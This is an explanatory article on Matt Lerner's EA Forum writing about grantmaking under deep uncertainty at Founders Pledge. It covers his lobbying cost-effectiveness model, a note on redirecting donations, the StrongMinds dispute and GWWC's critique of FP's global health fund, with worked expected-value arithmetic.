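# Matt Lerner's EA Forum writing on grantmaking under deep uncertainty

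## Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge and the posts in question

Matt Lerner is a quantitative social scientist who heads research at Founders Pledge (FP), a nonprofit whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, pledge part of their proceeds to charity and receive research-based advice on giving. He also writes on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that uses evidence and explicit reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Much of his writing there is about how a funder should choose between grants when nobody can measure or predict the results of some of them with any confidence. Results are relatively easy to measure and predict for malaria nets, and much harder for a think-tank project on how to stop a nuclear war from escalating.

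In the hardest cases, funders face deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on the right model of a problem or on the probabilities in it. For example, there have not been enough nuclear wars to calculate from past cases how much a given grant lowers the risk of another. Lerner argues, roughly, that a funder should make an estimate anyway, accept that many grants will fail, and spend time reducing the uncertainty only where that time would do more good than further grants. He has developed most of this view in arguments about lobbying and global health, and only a little of it in arguments about catastrophes.

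Lerner took over FP's research team in July 2021 and is now Managing Director, Research, according to his Founders Pledge staff biography, *Matt Lerner*. Before FP he worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and the Economist. His earlier research included large surveys of entrepreneurs in developing countries and an open-source toolkit for measuring the returns to education. He wrote his graduate thesis on direct cash transfers, which FP now uses as its benchmark for comparing charities. He calls himself a "so-called superforecaster", a term for someone with an unusually accurate record of predicting events.

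On his Forum profile, Lerner states that his posts and comments represent his own opinions and not FP's unless he notes otherwise, which he does quite often. He opened a reply about FP's global health fund with his job title and wrote "we at FP think". In an argument over whether nuclear war could cause extinction, by contrast, he wrote of "my position". The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what FP has committed itself to, and it is easy to miss because both kinds of comment appear under his name on the Forum.

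### How Founders Pledge moves money

A member of FP signs a legally binding pledge to give. FP's staff then try to influence where the money goes through research reports, individual advice and events. Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report* counts 15 events that year, including dinners with expert speakers and four-day retreats, with 173 members attending. When a member follows a recommendation, FP calls the result an advised grant. The member decides where the money goes, and FP typically handles the transfer.

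FP also runs managed funds, which are pools of money that its own experts grant out. According to the EA Forum's *Founders Pledge* entry, FP launched one fund for global health and development and another for climate change in 2020. The Patient Philanthropy Fund followed in 2021. It invests its money by default, potentially for centuries, until its managers see an exceptional opportunity to safeguard the long-term future. In 2022 FP opened the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund to address threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous new technologies.

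The split between advised grants and funds has confused people who follow FP closely. In *All of Matt_Lerner's Comments + Replies*, Lerner described FP's plans to grow in the United States in 2024, and a Forum user called Linch asked what FP was for. Linch had read on FP's website that it had about 50 employees, some $10 billion in pledges and about $1 billion moved to charities after roughly seven years of work. But the public fund pages listed $9.1 million for climate, $5.3 million for global catastrophic risks, $1.3 million for global health and next to nothing from the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Those figures add up to $15.7 million, or about 1.6 per cent of the $1 billion.

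Linch suggested several explanations for the gap. FP might be a broad-tent effort to get startup founders giving, without a narrow focus on impact, or a research organisation with a philanthropic arm attached. Or most of its useful work might happen in private, in which case the funds were a poor guide to that work.

Lerner replied that the figures were "easily reconciled" because most of the money moves through advice to members, and those grants are mostly not public. Members also use FP's infrastructure to give to many organisations they choose themselves, regardless of its recommendations. The funds were fairly new, and even some grants on the fund pages were members' grants that the fund managers had advised on. He wanted the funds to grow a lot so that FP could do more active grantmaking. He described FP's mandate as a mix of helping successful entrepreneurs give, whatever the cause,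 and steering as much of that giving as it can towards the most effective uses. His own team then had 11 people, covering animal welfare, global health and long-term risks, with climate as a separate strand.

He took a firmer line in another comment, writing that after many internal conversations FP had broadly settled on the view that helping members give somewhat better within a favourite field, such as American education or the arts, would be "a kind of value drift". FP instead tries to move money to the best options it can find. This is a demanding standard for an organisation whose members are free to ignore it, and it explains why so much of Lerner's writing is about how to identify the best options.

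The reply to Linch was accurate when written, around the turn of 2024, but the funds have since grown. In Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), the fund's manager, Johannes Ackva, put its investments at about $40 million in 2025 and planned at least as much again for 2026. The 2025 figure alone is more than four times everything Linch had found on that fund's public list. On catastrophic risk, Founders Pledge founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in 2025 with Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie, to pool money for projects too large for a single funder. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12 of them for a total of $5.44 million, or about $450,000 each, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*.

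### The July 2025 post on ten large grants

Lerner returned to the confusion about FP in July 2025, when he crossposted *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* to the Forum. Hannah Yang, who leads communications for FP's research team, wrote the text, and Lerner added an introduction. He named three misconceptions he often encountered: that FP works only on climate, that its members' interests primarily drive it, and that it does not move very much money. He also announced a plan to roughly triple FP's giving to highly cost-effective opportunities over five years.

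On the last misconception, Yang reported that more than $323 million had gone over ten years to organisations that FP had identified as high-impact. That is about a third of the billion dollars in Linch's question, though the two figures come from different dates and may not count the same things. If the comparison holds even loosely, most of the money passing through FP went to charities that members picked for themselves. Lerner's denial about members' interests therefore makes most sense as a claim about how his team chooses its recommendations, not about where all the members' money ends up.

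The list itself answers the point about climate. Its ten grants add up to about $44 million, of which climate took $12.5 million and global health and development $24.4 million. The remaining $7.4 million or so, a sixth of the total, went to catastrophic risks in three grants:

- $3 million in 2023 to start the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which is developing a common way to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can use them to build a dangerous virus.
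- $2.5 million, committed in 2023, for a three-year project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on keeping a limited nuclear exchange from turning into an all-out one.
- $1.86 million in 2022 to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university institute that studies the dangers of new military technologies.

Yang's descriptions of ten of the largest grants illustrate the problem that occupies Lerner, although the grants aren't a representative sample and she wrote the descriptions to present FP's work at its best. For the biggest health and development grant, $8 million to an African education programme called Teaching at the Right Level, Yang could give a cost of $3 to $15 per student and report that pupils typically double or triple their reading and maths proficiency within a year. For a $6.4 million grant to help governments expand proven anti-poverty programmes,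 she could use historical rates to forecast about forty launches and fifteen successes. She gives no comparable figures for the three catastrophic-risk grants. She describes what the grantees do and why it might matter, but a reader can't use this to estimate how much risk is reduced per dollar.

### What Lerner has written, and what he has not

Lerner's Forum list of posts had six entries on 27 March 2026. Two are unrelated to grantmaking under uncertainty: a link to a paper on carbon taxation from 2019 and a job advertisement for the Economist from September 2025. *Informational Lobbying: Theory and Effectiveness*, from July 2020, is the only long essay. It reviews research on whether lobbying works and includes a rough cost-effectiveness calculation. Lerner published it a year before he began leading FP's research, so it is poor evidence of how the team works under him.

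His page of "quick takes", the Forum's format for short notes, dates from December 2019. He also wrote an informal mathematical note on when it is worth redirecting donations within a low-impact cause, which he introduced as preliminary and "most likely somehow wrong". The other two entries, both shared work, are the crosspost of Yang's article and *Measuring Good Better*, an October 2022 post under the name of Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator. *Measuring Good Better* deals with how different evaluators quantify the good that charities do. When a commenter noted how similar the four organisations' numbers were, Lerner pointed out that FP's method borrowed weights from two of the others, GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

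Everything else is in his comments, of which there are more than 120. They include his defence of FP's recommendation of StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression with group therapy, his reply when the donor organisation Giving What We Can declined to recommend FP's global health fund, his remarks on nuclear war and, among the most recent, a sceptical comment on grants for forecasting. The comments are awkward evidence for his settled views because he was answering other people's questions, wrote at least one comment on his phone, and sometimes shifted his position during a thread. But they let readers see informed critics' objections directly beside his answers.

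Lerner has not written an essay setting out a method for catastrophic-risk grants in his posts or comments. His colleagues have written much more about catastrophic risk. According to the EA Forum's list of posts about FP, Christian Ruhl announced the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2022 and wrote a long report on nuclear risk in 2023, and Tom Barnes wrote a 2024 guide to AI risk for philanthropists. Ackva's 2023 post on evaluating relative impact in "high-uncertainty contexts" is about climate. The closest thing to a general statement of method is a talk from the EA Global conference in London in spring 2026, which is also about climate. In the introduction to *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026), FP traces the approach to 2021 and says it hopes to release the underlying tool to organisations in other fields. FP does not present the talk as Lerner's work.

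Any account of Lerner's position on catastrophic-risk grants is therefore partly inference. For example, he defended tolerating some error in small global health grants, but readers can only infer whether the same defence applies to a nuclear-policy grant.

### The working vocabulary

One invented example illustrates most of the technical terms that Lerner and his critics share. Suppose a funder has $100,000 and two proposals. The safe one is a health programme that will certainly avert 1,000 DALYs. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a unit of health loss that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health, so averting one gains roughly a year of healthy life. The risky one is a campaign to change a national health policy, with a 5 per cent chance of averting 40,000 DALYs and a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

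The expected value of a grant is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the campaign this is

0.05 × 40,000 + 0.95 × 0 = 2,000 DALYs,

twice the value of the safe programme. A risk-neutral funder ranks grants by expected value alone and picks the campaign, knowing that it will probably fail. A risk-averse funder attaches some penalty to the high chance of failure and may pick the health programme. Lerner describes FP's approach as risk-neutral.

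Evaluators often express such results as multiples of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. If $100,000 in cash did as much good as averting 100 DALYs (again an invented figure), the health programme would score 10x and the campaign 20x. The 20x is a probability-weighted average, since the campaign will turn out to have been worth either 400x or nothing. A cost-effectiveness analysis is a document that sets out a calculation like this one and its assumptions.

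The main problem is the 5 per cent estimate. The campaign matches the health programme's 1,000 DALYs at a 2.5 per cent chance of success (0.025 × 40,000). If the true chance is 2 per cent, the campaign is worth only 800 DALYs and the risk-neutral funder has made the wrong choice. Few people could tell a 2 per cent chance from 5 per cent by judgement, and experience corrects the mistake slowly. A funder who backed twenty such campaigns, each with an independent 5 per cent chance, would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing them all fail, so twenty failures in a row would be weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

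The funder could pay for research before deciding. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before a decision, and it is zero if no answer would change the decision. Suppose a study would move the estimate of the campaign's chance of success from 5 per cent to either 4 or 6 per cent. Both figures are above the break-even point, so the funder would back the campaign either way and the study would be worth nothing to this decision. With a perfect forecast, the funder would back the campaign in the 5 per cent of cases where it was going to succeed and the health programme in all the others, for an expected 2,950 DALYs instead of 2,000. The forecast is therefore worth at most the difference, 950 DALYs.

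## Small sums that might move large ones: lobbying and redirected donations

Lerner's longest Forum piece, *Informational Lobbying* (2020), is about grants that, like the invented health-policy campaign, usually fail but would do an enormous amount of good if they worked. It begins with the Tullock paradox, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which is the puzzle of why people spend so little on influencing government decisions that are worth huge sums to them. Lerner's example was the American car industry, which in 2019 sold nearly half a trillion dollars' worth of vehicles and spent $70 million on lobbying, about 0.01 per cent of sales.

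Firms may spend little on lobbying because they know it barely works, or because it works so well that a small outlay is enough. In the second case, lobbying offers a lot of leverage, meaning dollars redirected, or policy value changed, per dollar spent on influencing them, and a charitable funder might be able to use it too. Lerner, who was not yet at FP, spent about 100 hours over several months trying to find out which explanation is right. He considered only informational lobbying, in which lobbyists talk directly to policymakers and their staff, and left out campaign contributions and grassroots campaigns. His review of the evidence covers only the US Congress.

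### The evidence that lobbying works

Lerner attached a confidence level to each of his five conclusions, and he withdrew two of them within three weeks of publishing.

| Conclusion | Confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Informational lobbying can change policy | 85% | Stands |
| Well-resourced groups succeed no more often, in general, than poorer opponents | 80% | Withdrawn |
| Per dollar, lobbying against a proposal works better than lobbying for one | 70% | Stands |
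| Lobbying works better on issues the public is not following | 65% | Withdrawn |
| The side that lobbies more is slightly more likely to win | 60% | Stands |

The claim about resources surprised two commenters, Jamie Harris and Johannes Ackva (who posts as jackva and already worked at FP). Lerner explained that he had meant something narrower. He had found fairly consistent evidence that groups win more often when they outspend their opponents on a particular policy, but no real evidence that just having more money helps. His main source was a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed a random sample of issues in Washington for four years. Harris pointed out that Baumgartner's team attributed the weak link between money and success to rich groups having won earlier rounds, so that the status quo already suited them. Lerner then struck the conclusion and wrote that the evidence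 did not justify even 50 per cent confidence in it. He had dropped the claim about public attention a few days earlier.

Some of the studies behind the 85 per cent claim report very high returns. Goldstein and You (2017) compared American cities' spending on lobbying with the federal money they received. To separate cause from correlation, they used the fact that cities with a direct flight to Washington lobby more. Lerner estimates that their results imply an extra dollar of lobbying brought in about $50 in earmarks (funds that Congress assigns to a named project) and $2,600 in stimulus grants. He found their checks convincing but noted that a direct flight might also make legislators more familiar with a city, which would undermine the comparison. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) found a return of $5 per dollar for universities, but only for those represented on the committees that allocate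 the money. Both studies are about winning a share of federal spending, which is rather different from persuading a government to change its nuclear posture.

Reviews of the whole field are less encouraging. Burstein and Linton (2002) collected 230 estimated effects from 53 articles and judged about a fifth of them large enough to matter. Lerner's answer to whether lobbying works was "a very heavily qualified yes". He suspected that researchers leave null results unpublished, and he advised against using any number from the published work for lobbying's effectiveness.

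Animal Ask, a group that researches campaigns for animal advocates, later reached the same conclusion more systematically. Its researchers screened more than 4,500 search results and found 16 studies that estimated how often lobbying succeeds. In the 14 observational studies, success rates clustered around 50 per cent. The researchers suggested that this might only be because most contested issues have a winner and a loser, in which case the figure is useless for predicting the outcome of any particular campaign.

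Only one of the 16 studies measured how much difference lobbying made. In 2009 Daniel Bergan reported an experiment in which an anti-smoking coalition emailed 72 state legislators in New Hampshire and did not email 71 others. In the first of two key votes, 62 per cent of the emailed group supported a smoke-free workplace bill, compared with 48 per cent of the others. In the second, the figures were 50 and 42 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of that size. Lerner had written that he knew of no controlled experiment on informational lobbying. An email campaign may fall outside his definition, but few if any published studies come closer.

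### A portfolio of unopposed policies

Lerner proposed that funders spread modest sums across many policies, most of which would fail. They would list policies with very high expected value and little chance of doing harm, then pick those least likely to face organised opposition. For each one they would work out the cheapest useful step, such as rewording an existing bill or finding a legislator to champion it. They would track their results and, ideally, run experiments. Unlike ordinary lobbyists, who promote whatever a client pays for, they would choose issues partly for their chance of success and avoid crowded fights such as climate change.

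His sample list included several policies on catastrophic risk:

- Taking American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) off hair-trigger alert, so that nobody can launch them within minutes.
- Adopting the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for safe and beneficial AI, as national policy.
- Setting aside a contingency fund for disease outbreaks.
- Enabling programmes to reduce the threat from North Korea's weapons through cooperation.

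He warned that some of these would meet serious opposition and said they were meant to illustrate the idea. He also gave precedents. An adviser to a congressional committee apparently prompted the 1991 legislation that made NASA investigate how to detect and deflect asteroids. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for research on nuclear arms control that led to a report. Ashton Carter, who co-wrote it, briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar and apparently helped write their bill. These cases show that cheap interventions can have large effects, but not how often they do, because Lerner picked successes.

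Harris challenged the criterion on which the plan depends most, a lack of opposition. Baumgartner's team had found 17 issues with only one side lobbying, and had concluded that a lack of opposition was "a good predictor of failure". Proposals often went unopposed because they had little chance of succeeding. Lerner conceded that his wording had been sloppy and that he had meant weak opposition as well as none. He added that opponents may reasonably wait until a proposal becomes a threat. That is plausible, but it makes the plan harder to carry out, because a funder can't tell from the initial silence whether a policy is truly unopposed.

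Stephen Clare, who also worked at FP at the time, asked why the essay listed only changes to lobby for when it had found that lobbying for the status quo works best. Lerner agreed that his examples were probably not the best ones to lobby for. But he doubted that funders should concentrate on opposing harmful proposals, because these often provoke opposition anyway and an extra opponent may add little. Animal Ask's researchers made the related point that a group that lobbies for something that would have happened anyway will have an excellent record despite having no effect.

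Clare was also uneasy about the missiles, because taking them off hair-trigger alert seemed so obviously good and easy that he thought something inside the government had to be preventing it. Lerner thought this was probably true in that case but warned against assuming it in general, since sometimes nobody has pushed for the change. Ackva's worry about the Tullock paradox was that opponents might quickly match any new spending, so money that looks as though it should buy influence would only raise everyone's costs. He also suggested that large employers get their way without much lobbying because politicians care about jobs in their districts, an advantage that a charity with no employees there would lack.

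A commenter called lukeprog recommended lobbying executive agencies, which are less powerful than Congress but often easier to influence. Lerner replied that the same ease lets the next administration undo an agency's rule, whereas a law becomes part of a status quo that is hard to change. He saw this durability as a major advantage for policies meant to last. Ben West, who had worked on healthcare policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, had seen officials redefine "high-quality" care from outperforming other providers to reporting any data at all, which made one programme nearly useless. He had also seen plenty of rules survive because changing them was too much trouble.

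### What the simulation implies

At the end of the essay, Lerner estimated the cost-effectiveness of such a programme by drawing thousands of imaginary policies at random. He used these assumptions, in which each range covers 95 per cent of cases:

- Lobbying for one policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million.
- It changes the chance of the policy happening by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.5.
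- The policy, if it happens, is worth between 1 and 100 million DALYs.
- One policy in ten turns out to do harm instead of good.

Cost and impact follow log-normal distributions, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The change in probability follows a normal distribution.

The median result was $879 per DALY, which is poor by the standards of good global health charities. The 95 per cent interval ran from −$157,632 to $27,974,720, so wide that it rules out almost nothing. There was a 20 per cent chance of a cost between $0 and $50 per DALY, the range Lerner called the "sweet spot".

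A negative cost per DALY means the funder paid for lobbying and people lost healthy life as a result. These figures are easy to misread, because −$10 is far worse than −$150,000. A million dollars spent at −$10 per DALY destroys 100,000 years of healthy life, while the same sum at −$150,000 destroys about seven. When results are ranked by cost per DALY, negative ones fall below the cheapest successes, which lowers the median and makes a programme look cheaper. Lerner noticed that reducing the chance of harm raised the cost per DALY, and attributed this to continued spending on policies of little value. Much of the increase comes from the ranking. Removing the harmful policies would increase the programme's expected value by a quarter.

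Lerner did not report the expected value, but his inputs are enough to calculate it. The average cost is about $1.6 million per policy. The average impact is about 620 million DALYs, although the median is only 10,000, because a log-normal distribution this wide has a very long upper tail. Multiplying the average impact by the 2.5 per cent change in probability, and by 0.8 to allow for the harmful tenth, gives about 12.5 million DALYs per policy. Dividing the average cost by this figure gives about $0.13 per DALY, several thousand times better than Lerner's median.

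Nearly all of this comes from the one in forty policies worth more than 100 million DALYs. If each of those counts as exactly 100 million (very roughly, three million early deaths), the cost rises to about $18 per DALY. A risk-neutral funder would be happy with either number, though whether funders should be risk-neutral is in dispute. But no realistic portfolio would contain enough policies for its results to approach the average. A policy has a one in forty chance of being in the top group, and lobbying then has about a one in forty chance of changing the outcome. Allowing for harmful policies, a funder should expect one such success in roughly 1,800 attempts, at a total cost of about $2.8 billion.

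Lerner concluded from variations on the model that a portfolio should include as many long-term and catastrophic-risk policies as possible, since those have the largest potential benefits. Mistakes about whether a policy helps or harms also matter more when the stakes are larger, so he suggested favouring policies that improve how institutions make decisions. The arithmetic supports including the largest policies, but the model assumes that a policy worth a billion DALYs is as easy to influence as one worth ten. If the biggest policies are much harder to move, as Clare suspected of the missiles, most of the benefit behind the $0.13 estimate disappears.

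Clare questioned Lerner's use of a bell curve for the chance of success. He expected a flatter distribution, or a split between policies that are nearly impossible to advance and policies that the right spending would reliably secure. Lerner accepted that his choice was probably not the best. The shape alone doesn't change the expected value. If half the policies had a zero chance and half had 5 per cent, the average would still be 2.5 per cent. The shape matters if lobbyists can tell the two groups apart and spend only on the promising one. Clare asked whether they could. Lerner didn't know, but he thought lobbyists might manage something similar by starting small and stopping when they made no progress.

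Ackva thought the essay would have been better without the model, which ignored context and strategy even though the literature review had stressed that success depends on both. He wanted separate models for different situations, such as promoting a new idea or preventing a rollback. He also objected that Lerner had treated spending and success as unrelated, when competent lobbyists presumably spend more where their prospects are better. Lerner replied that a correlation would make the final estimate more uncertain, but he used a formula for multiplying two quantities, and calculating cost per DALY requires dividing them. Ackva was right that the correlation would narrow the range. Lerner came to accept the idea of separate models and said the exercise had mainly helped him see what lobbying would have to achieve to be worthwhile.

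When a Forum user named Ben Stewart later cited the central 2.5 per cent figure, Lerner replied that it was "intended to be illustrative" and based only on a rough sense of the studies he had read. He considered it conservative. But the expected value is directly proportional to this figure, so if the true average were 0.25 per cent, the programme's expected value would be a tenth of the estimate.

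None of this put FP off, and Ackva invited him to present the essay to the organisation's journal club. Lerner told Harris that he wouldn't call himself optimistic about lobbying. He thought attempts to change policy were "extraordinarily unlikely to succeed" but might still be worth the money because some policies are so valuable.

### Moving money within a low-impact cause

Influencing donors is another way to get leverage. Suppose a large pool of charitable money is permanently committed to a cause that does very little good per dollar. Lerner examined whether it could be worth paying to improve how donors spend that money in a short mathematical note on the quick-takes page.

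He assumed that DALYs averted per dollar follow a log-normal distribution across the projects in the cause, with parameters μ and σ. The median project averts e^μ DALYs per dollar, and the project at the 90th percentile averts e^(μ + 1.28σ), because that percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. Moving one dollar from the first project to the second therefore gains

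e^μ × (e^(1.28σ) − 1) DALYs.

Now suppose that spending c dollars on persuasion moves x dollars in this way. The funder could instead have given the c dollars directly to a good charity which averts a DALY for $100, for a gain of c/100. Persuasion is at least as good if

c/x ≤ 100 × e^μ × (e^(1.28σ) − 1).

Lerner chose a very weak cause as his example, where averting a DALY costs between $100,000 and $100 million. That gives μ = −14.97 and σ = 1.76, so the median project costs about $3.2 million per DALY and the 90th-percentile project about $330,000. The right-hand side comes to 0.00027, so each dollar spent on persuasion would have to move about $3,700, a ratio Lerner rounded to 4,000 to 1. The result depends heavily on how much the projects differ. Halving σ would raise the required leverage to about 15,000 to 1.

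Lerner also offered a rule of thumb for funders who know how much leverage is available. They need to make estimates for only two projects in the cause, a typical one and one close to the best, and check whether the gap between them is big enough. This is much less work than evaluating every project, although he wondered whether a real 90th-percentile project exists in every cause.

### "Better" giving and "best" giving

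Lerner returned to the idea in response to *Marginally More Effective Altruism*, a post by the Forum user AppliedDivinityStudies (2025). AppliedDivinityStudies asked readers to compare a donor who gives away $100,000 a year and will follow any advice with one who gives $100 million but insists on spending it in the United States. He or she argued that effective altruists neglect the second donor, and used the Azim Premji Foundation, an Indian education funder with a $21 billion endowment, to show what they might be missing. If $20 billion of the foundation's giving went from 1 per cent as effective as GiveWell's recommended charities to 10 per cent, the gain would equal $1.8 billion given to those charities. The author admitted that the numbers were largely made up.

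DavidNash, who advises people on this kind of work, replied that the area was less neglected than the post suggested, and named several organisations that advise donors outside effective altruism, including FP. Lerner thought this reply missed the most promising reading of the post. In his example, one intervention saves a life for $1 million and another for $100,000, neither of which is impressive by the standards of effective altruism. Moving $1 billion from the first to the second would save 10,000 lives instead of 1,000. If the best charities save a life for about $5,000, it would be worth spending up to $45 million to bring about that move and save the additional 9,000 people.

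The leverage required here is only about 22 to 1, against nearly 4,000 to 1 in the earlier note. In both examples the better option is roughly ten times as good as the worse one, but the starting points differ. At $100 per DALY, a $5,000 life corresponds to 50 DALYs, so the weaker intervention in the new example costs $20,000 per DALY instead of $3.2 million. Mediocre causes are therefore far more promising targets than terrible ones. The $45 million limit assumes that the persuasion works. If it had a one in ten chance of moving the whole billion, a risk-neutral funder should pay at most $4.5 million.

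Lerner suggested looking for such leverage in government jobs, at large conventional foundations, in some kinds of journalism and in research that clearly affects a decision, though he didn't expect the opportunities to be easy to find. Rethink Priorities similarly concluded in *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* that moving a funder from low to middling cost-effectiveness can compete with helping one who is already highly effective.

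The amount of money open to influence is easy to overestimate, though. The original post cited the $44 billion in "recommendations" handled by DAFgiving360, which manages charitable accounts for clients of the broker Charles Schwab. A commenter with a similar account explained that the donors make those recommendations and the company approves nearly all of them. Someone working there would therefore have almost no say over where the money goes.

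DavidNash told Lerner he agreed that there was impact to be found. He said he had been adding context about existing work, not discouraging people from pursuing it. He had recommended the wider field to many of the people he advises.

FP still avoids this kind of work itself because it worries about value drift, which Lerner expected to reduce its impact over the medium and long term. His objection to "better" giving is about its effect on FP as an organisation, and he was happy for others to try it. He didn't estimate how much impact FP would lose to drift, so his argument doesn't settle whether FP should turn down a member who has $1 billion for American schools and is willing to listen.

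## How sure a funder should be before giving

Lerner's figures for lobbying and for redirected donations depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. A funder with such an estimate can spend more time improving it or act on it and move on to the next proposal. Since joining FP, Lerner has argued for acting on it, at least when the grant is small. His critics reply that rough estimates tend to be too high, and that donors turn to evaluators because they expect somebody to have checked.

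Lerner's argument is about the cost of researchers' time. Suppose a team is considering a $100,000 grant that it rates at 12x, and could otherwise give the money to a charity it knows to be worth 10x. The 12x is an average: there is a 70 per cent chance that the grant is worth 15x and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 5x. Two weeks of research would reveal which. In 30 per cent of cases the team would then switch to the 10x charity, so the research is worth

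0.3 × (10 − 5) × $100,000 = $150,000,

measured in cash given through GiveDirectly. If the team could use those two weeks to find another $100,000 grant worth 15x, it would gain $500,000. It should therefore keep searching as long as its chance of finding one is above 30 per cent. A risk-neutral funder has no further reason to want certainty, because a narrower range around the same average is worth nothing in itself.

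The critics first doubt the 12x estimate. Rough estimates contain mistakes, so a funder who backs the proposals with the highest estimates will back too many that were overestimated. Most donors lack the time and training to rebuild the calculation, so it goes unchecked if the evaluator doesn't check it.

### The dispute over StrongMinds

At the end of 2022, a Forum user called Simon_M argued that StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression with group therapy in Uganda and Zambia, did not deserve its "top-rated" label on Giving What We Can's website. Giving What We Can used the label because Founders Pledge recommended the charity, and Founders Pledge's public report on it dated from 2019.

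Simon_M's main complaint was about the data. StrongMinds reported that patients' scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 13 points, but it attributed only 4.5 points of that to the treatment after comparing patients with people outside the therapy groups. It also reported that 99 per cent of patients in one trial were free of depression afterwards. It later lowered this to about 85 per cent because it concluded that patients gave flattering answers when their own therapist asked the questions.

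Lerner agreed that StrongMinds needed more data to reach the level of confidence GiveWell looks for. He wrote that Founders Pledge was risk-neutral and so did not aim for that level. The 2019 report was out of date, and StrongMinds scored 5x to 6x in a newer internal evaluation. He published the calculation and explained that it did little more than convert the Happier Lives Institute's estimates into Founders Pledge's format, with no discount for bias.

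Lerner thought it very likely that bias had inflated StrongMinds' results, though he did not believe the charity had invented them, since other studies supported this kind of therapy and it had agreed to a randomised trial. If bias accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, a 6x rating would fall to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2x, just above the 1x that FP then required for a recommendation. He cut his estimate of the chance that FP's next evaluation would come out between 5.5x and 7x from 80 per cent to about 40 per cent, and put the chance that FP would still recommend StrongMinds at 70 to 80 per cent. In a later thread he reported that subjective discounts, made before the randomised trial had any results, had brought the rating down to between 1x and 2x.

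Simon_M gave odds of his own, from which it is possible to calculate an expected value by taking the middle of each range:

| Value of StrongMinds | Simon_M's odds | Midpoint | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x to 8x | 10% | 6x | 0.60 |
| 1x to 4x | 25% | 2.5x | 0.63 |
| 0.5x to 1x | 35% | 0.75x | 0.26 |
| No effect | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **about 1.5x** |

Simon_M thought there was a 65 per cent chance that StrongMinds did less good than cash, yet his odds imply that it does 1.5 times as much good on average, which is the middle of Lerner's discounted range. Two-fifths of that average comes from the one-in-ten chance of a very good result. He gave these odds on the assumption that the Happier Lives Institute is right to measure good by people's reports of their own wellbeing, a view he gave only about 30 per cent credence. For his overall average to reach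 1x, StrongMinds would have to do about 0.8 times as much good as cash on the other views he took seriously.

Lerner and Simon_M therefore disagreed less about the numbers than about what to do with them. Lerner compared StrongMinds to deworming, which GiveWell supports on thin evidence because the benefits would be so large if they are real. Simon_M answered that this made it extremely important to find out whether they were real, and that StrongMinds seemed to be avoiding serious data analysis. Risk neutrality doesn't settle the matter in Lerner's favour, because he thought GiveWell's charities were about twice as cost-effective as StrongMinds, and a risk-neutral donor who was free to choose would have picked them.

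The dispute also showed that several endorsements can rest on little checking. GWWC had relied on FP, and FP had taken its figures from the Happier Lives Institute. Lerner said that FP did not take its partners' work on faith, and he had tested which assumptions would push StrongMinds below the bar. A commenter replied that individual donors do take such work largely on faith, and that they consult a recommender to delegate the "tire-kicking".

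The institute later cut its estimate of the benefit of a $1,000 donation to StrongMinds from 62 WELLBYs to 30, according to *Talking through depression*. (A WELLBY is a one-point gain in life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for one year.) The estimated benefit per person treated fell further, because the cost of treating one person had also dropped, from $170 to $63. It went from about 10.5 WELLBYs to 1.9, a fall of 82 per cent, which is close to the 80 per cent bias in Lerner's example.

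The trial results came out in July 2024 in *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda* (Baird, Ozler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 106 girls' clubs to therapy, therapy followed by a cash payment, or neither. A year after the therapy, 18 to 28 per cent of the girls who had received neither showed minimal depression, depending on the scale. Therapy raised that share by just over 5 percentage points, but the researchers could no longer detect an effect at 24 months. The girls who also received cash did worse than those who had therapy alone, possibly because the pandemic forced them to spend the money on their families' basic needs. Therapy cost $48 per girl invited, or a little under $1,000 for each additional girl with minimal depression a year later.

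Lerner had given a 65 to 70 per cent chance that the trial would detect an effect, and it did for the first year. The result is still poor evidence about StrongMinds' work with adult women, because StrongMinds had never used youth mentors as therapists, treated girls who were out of school or worked through a partner organisation. Uganda's schools also closed for 22 months soon after the sessions ended.

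It is unclear whether FP formally re-rated StrongMinds after the trial. Every Drop's *StrongMinds* page, last reviewed in May 2026, lists the charity as recommended by FP, but third-party listings can be out of date.

### Three questions about the health fund

A similar argument broke out in November 2024 over FP's Global Health and Development Fund, which often makes grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and has a bar of 10x. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, announced that GWWC would not recommend it. They had looked closely at three of the fund's larger grants and found a problem with each:

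- FP had rated one grant at 42x because somebody had typed an extra zero. The corrected figure was 12x.
- In another, FP applied an effect on older children to deaths at all ages of childhood, although most of these occur in the first few months of life. This overstated the benefit by about half, and correcting it took the grant below 10x.
- FP had given a new technology a 35 per cent chance of wide adoption, with little justification, and six months later it used 25 per cent without explaining the change. The lower figure also took the grant below 10x.

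GWWC was also worried that the fund's senior researcher, Rosie Bettle, had left and that FP had no adequate system of internal review. But it did not conclude that the fund was worse than GiveWell's. When the Forum user Vasco Grilo asked how the fund could still be competitive after such errors, Aidan Whitfield answered that caution elsewhere in FP's calculations might have made up for them, and that FP had left out some benefits.

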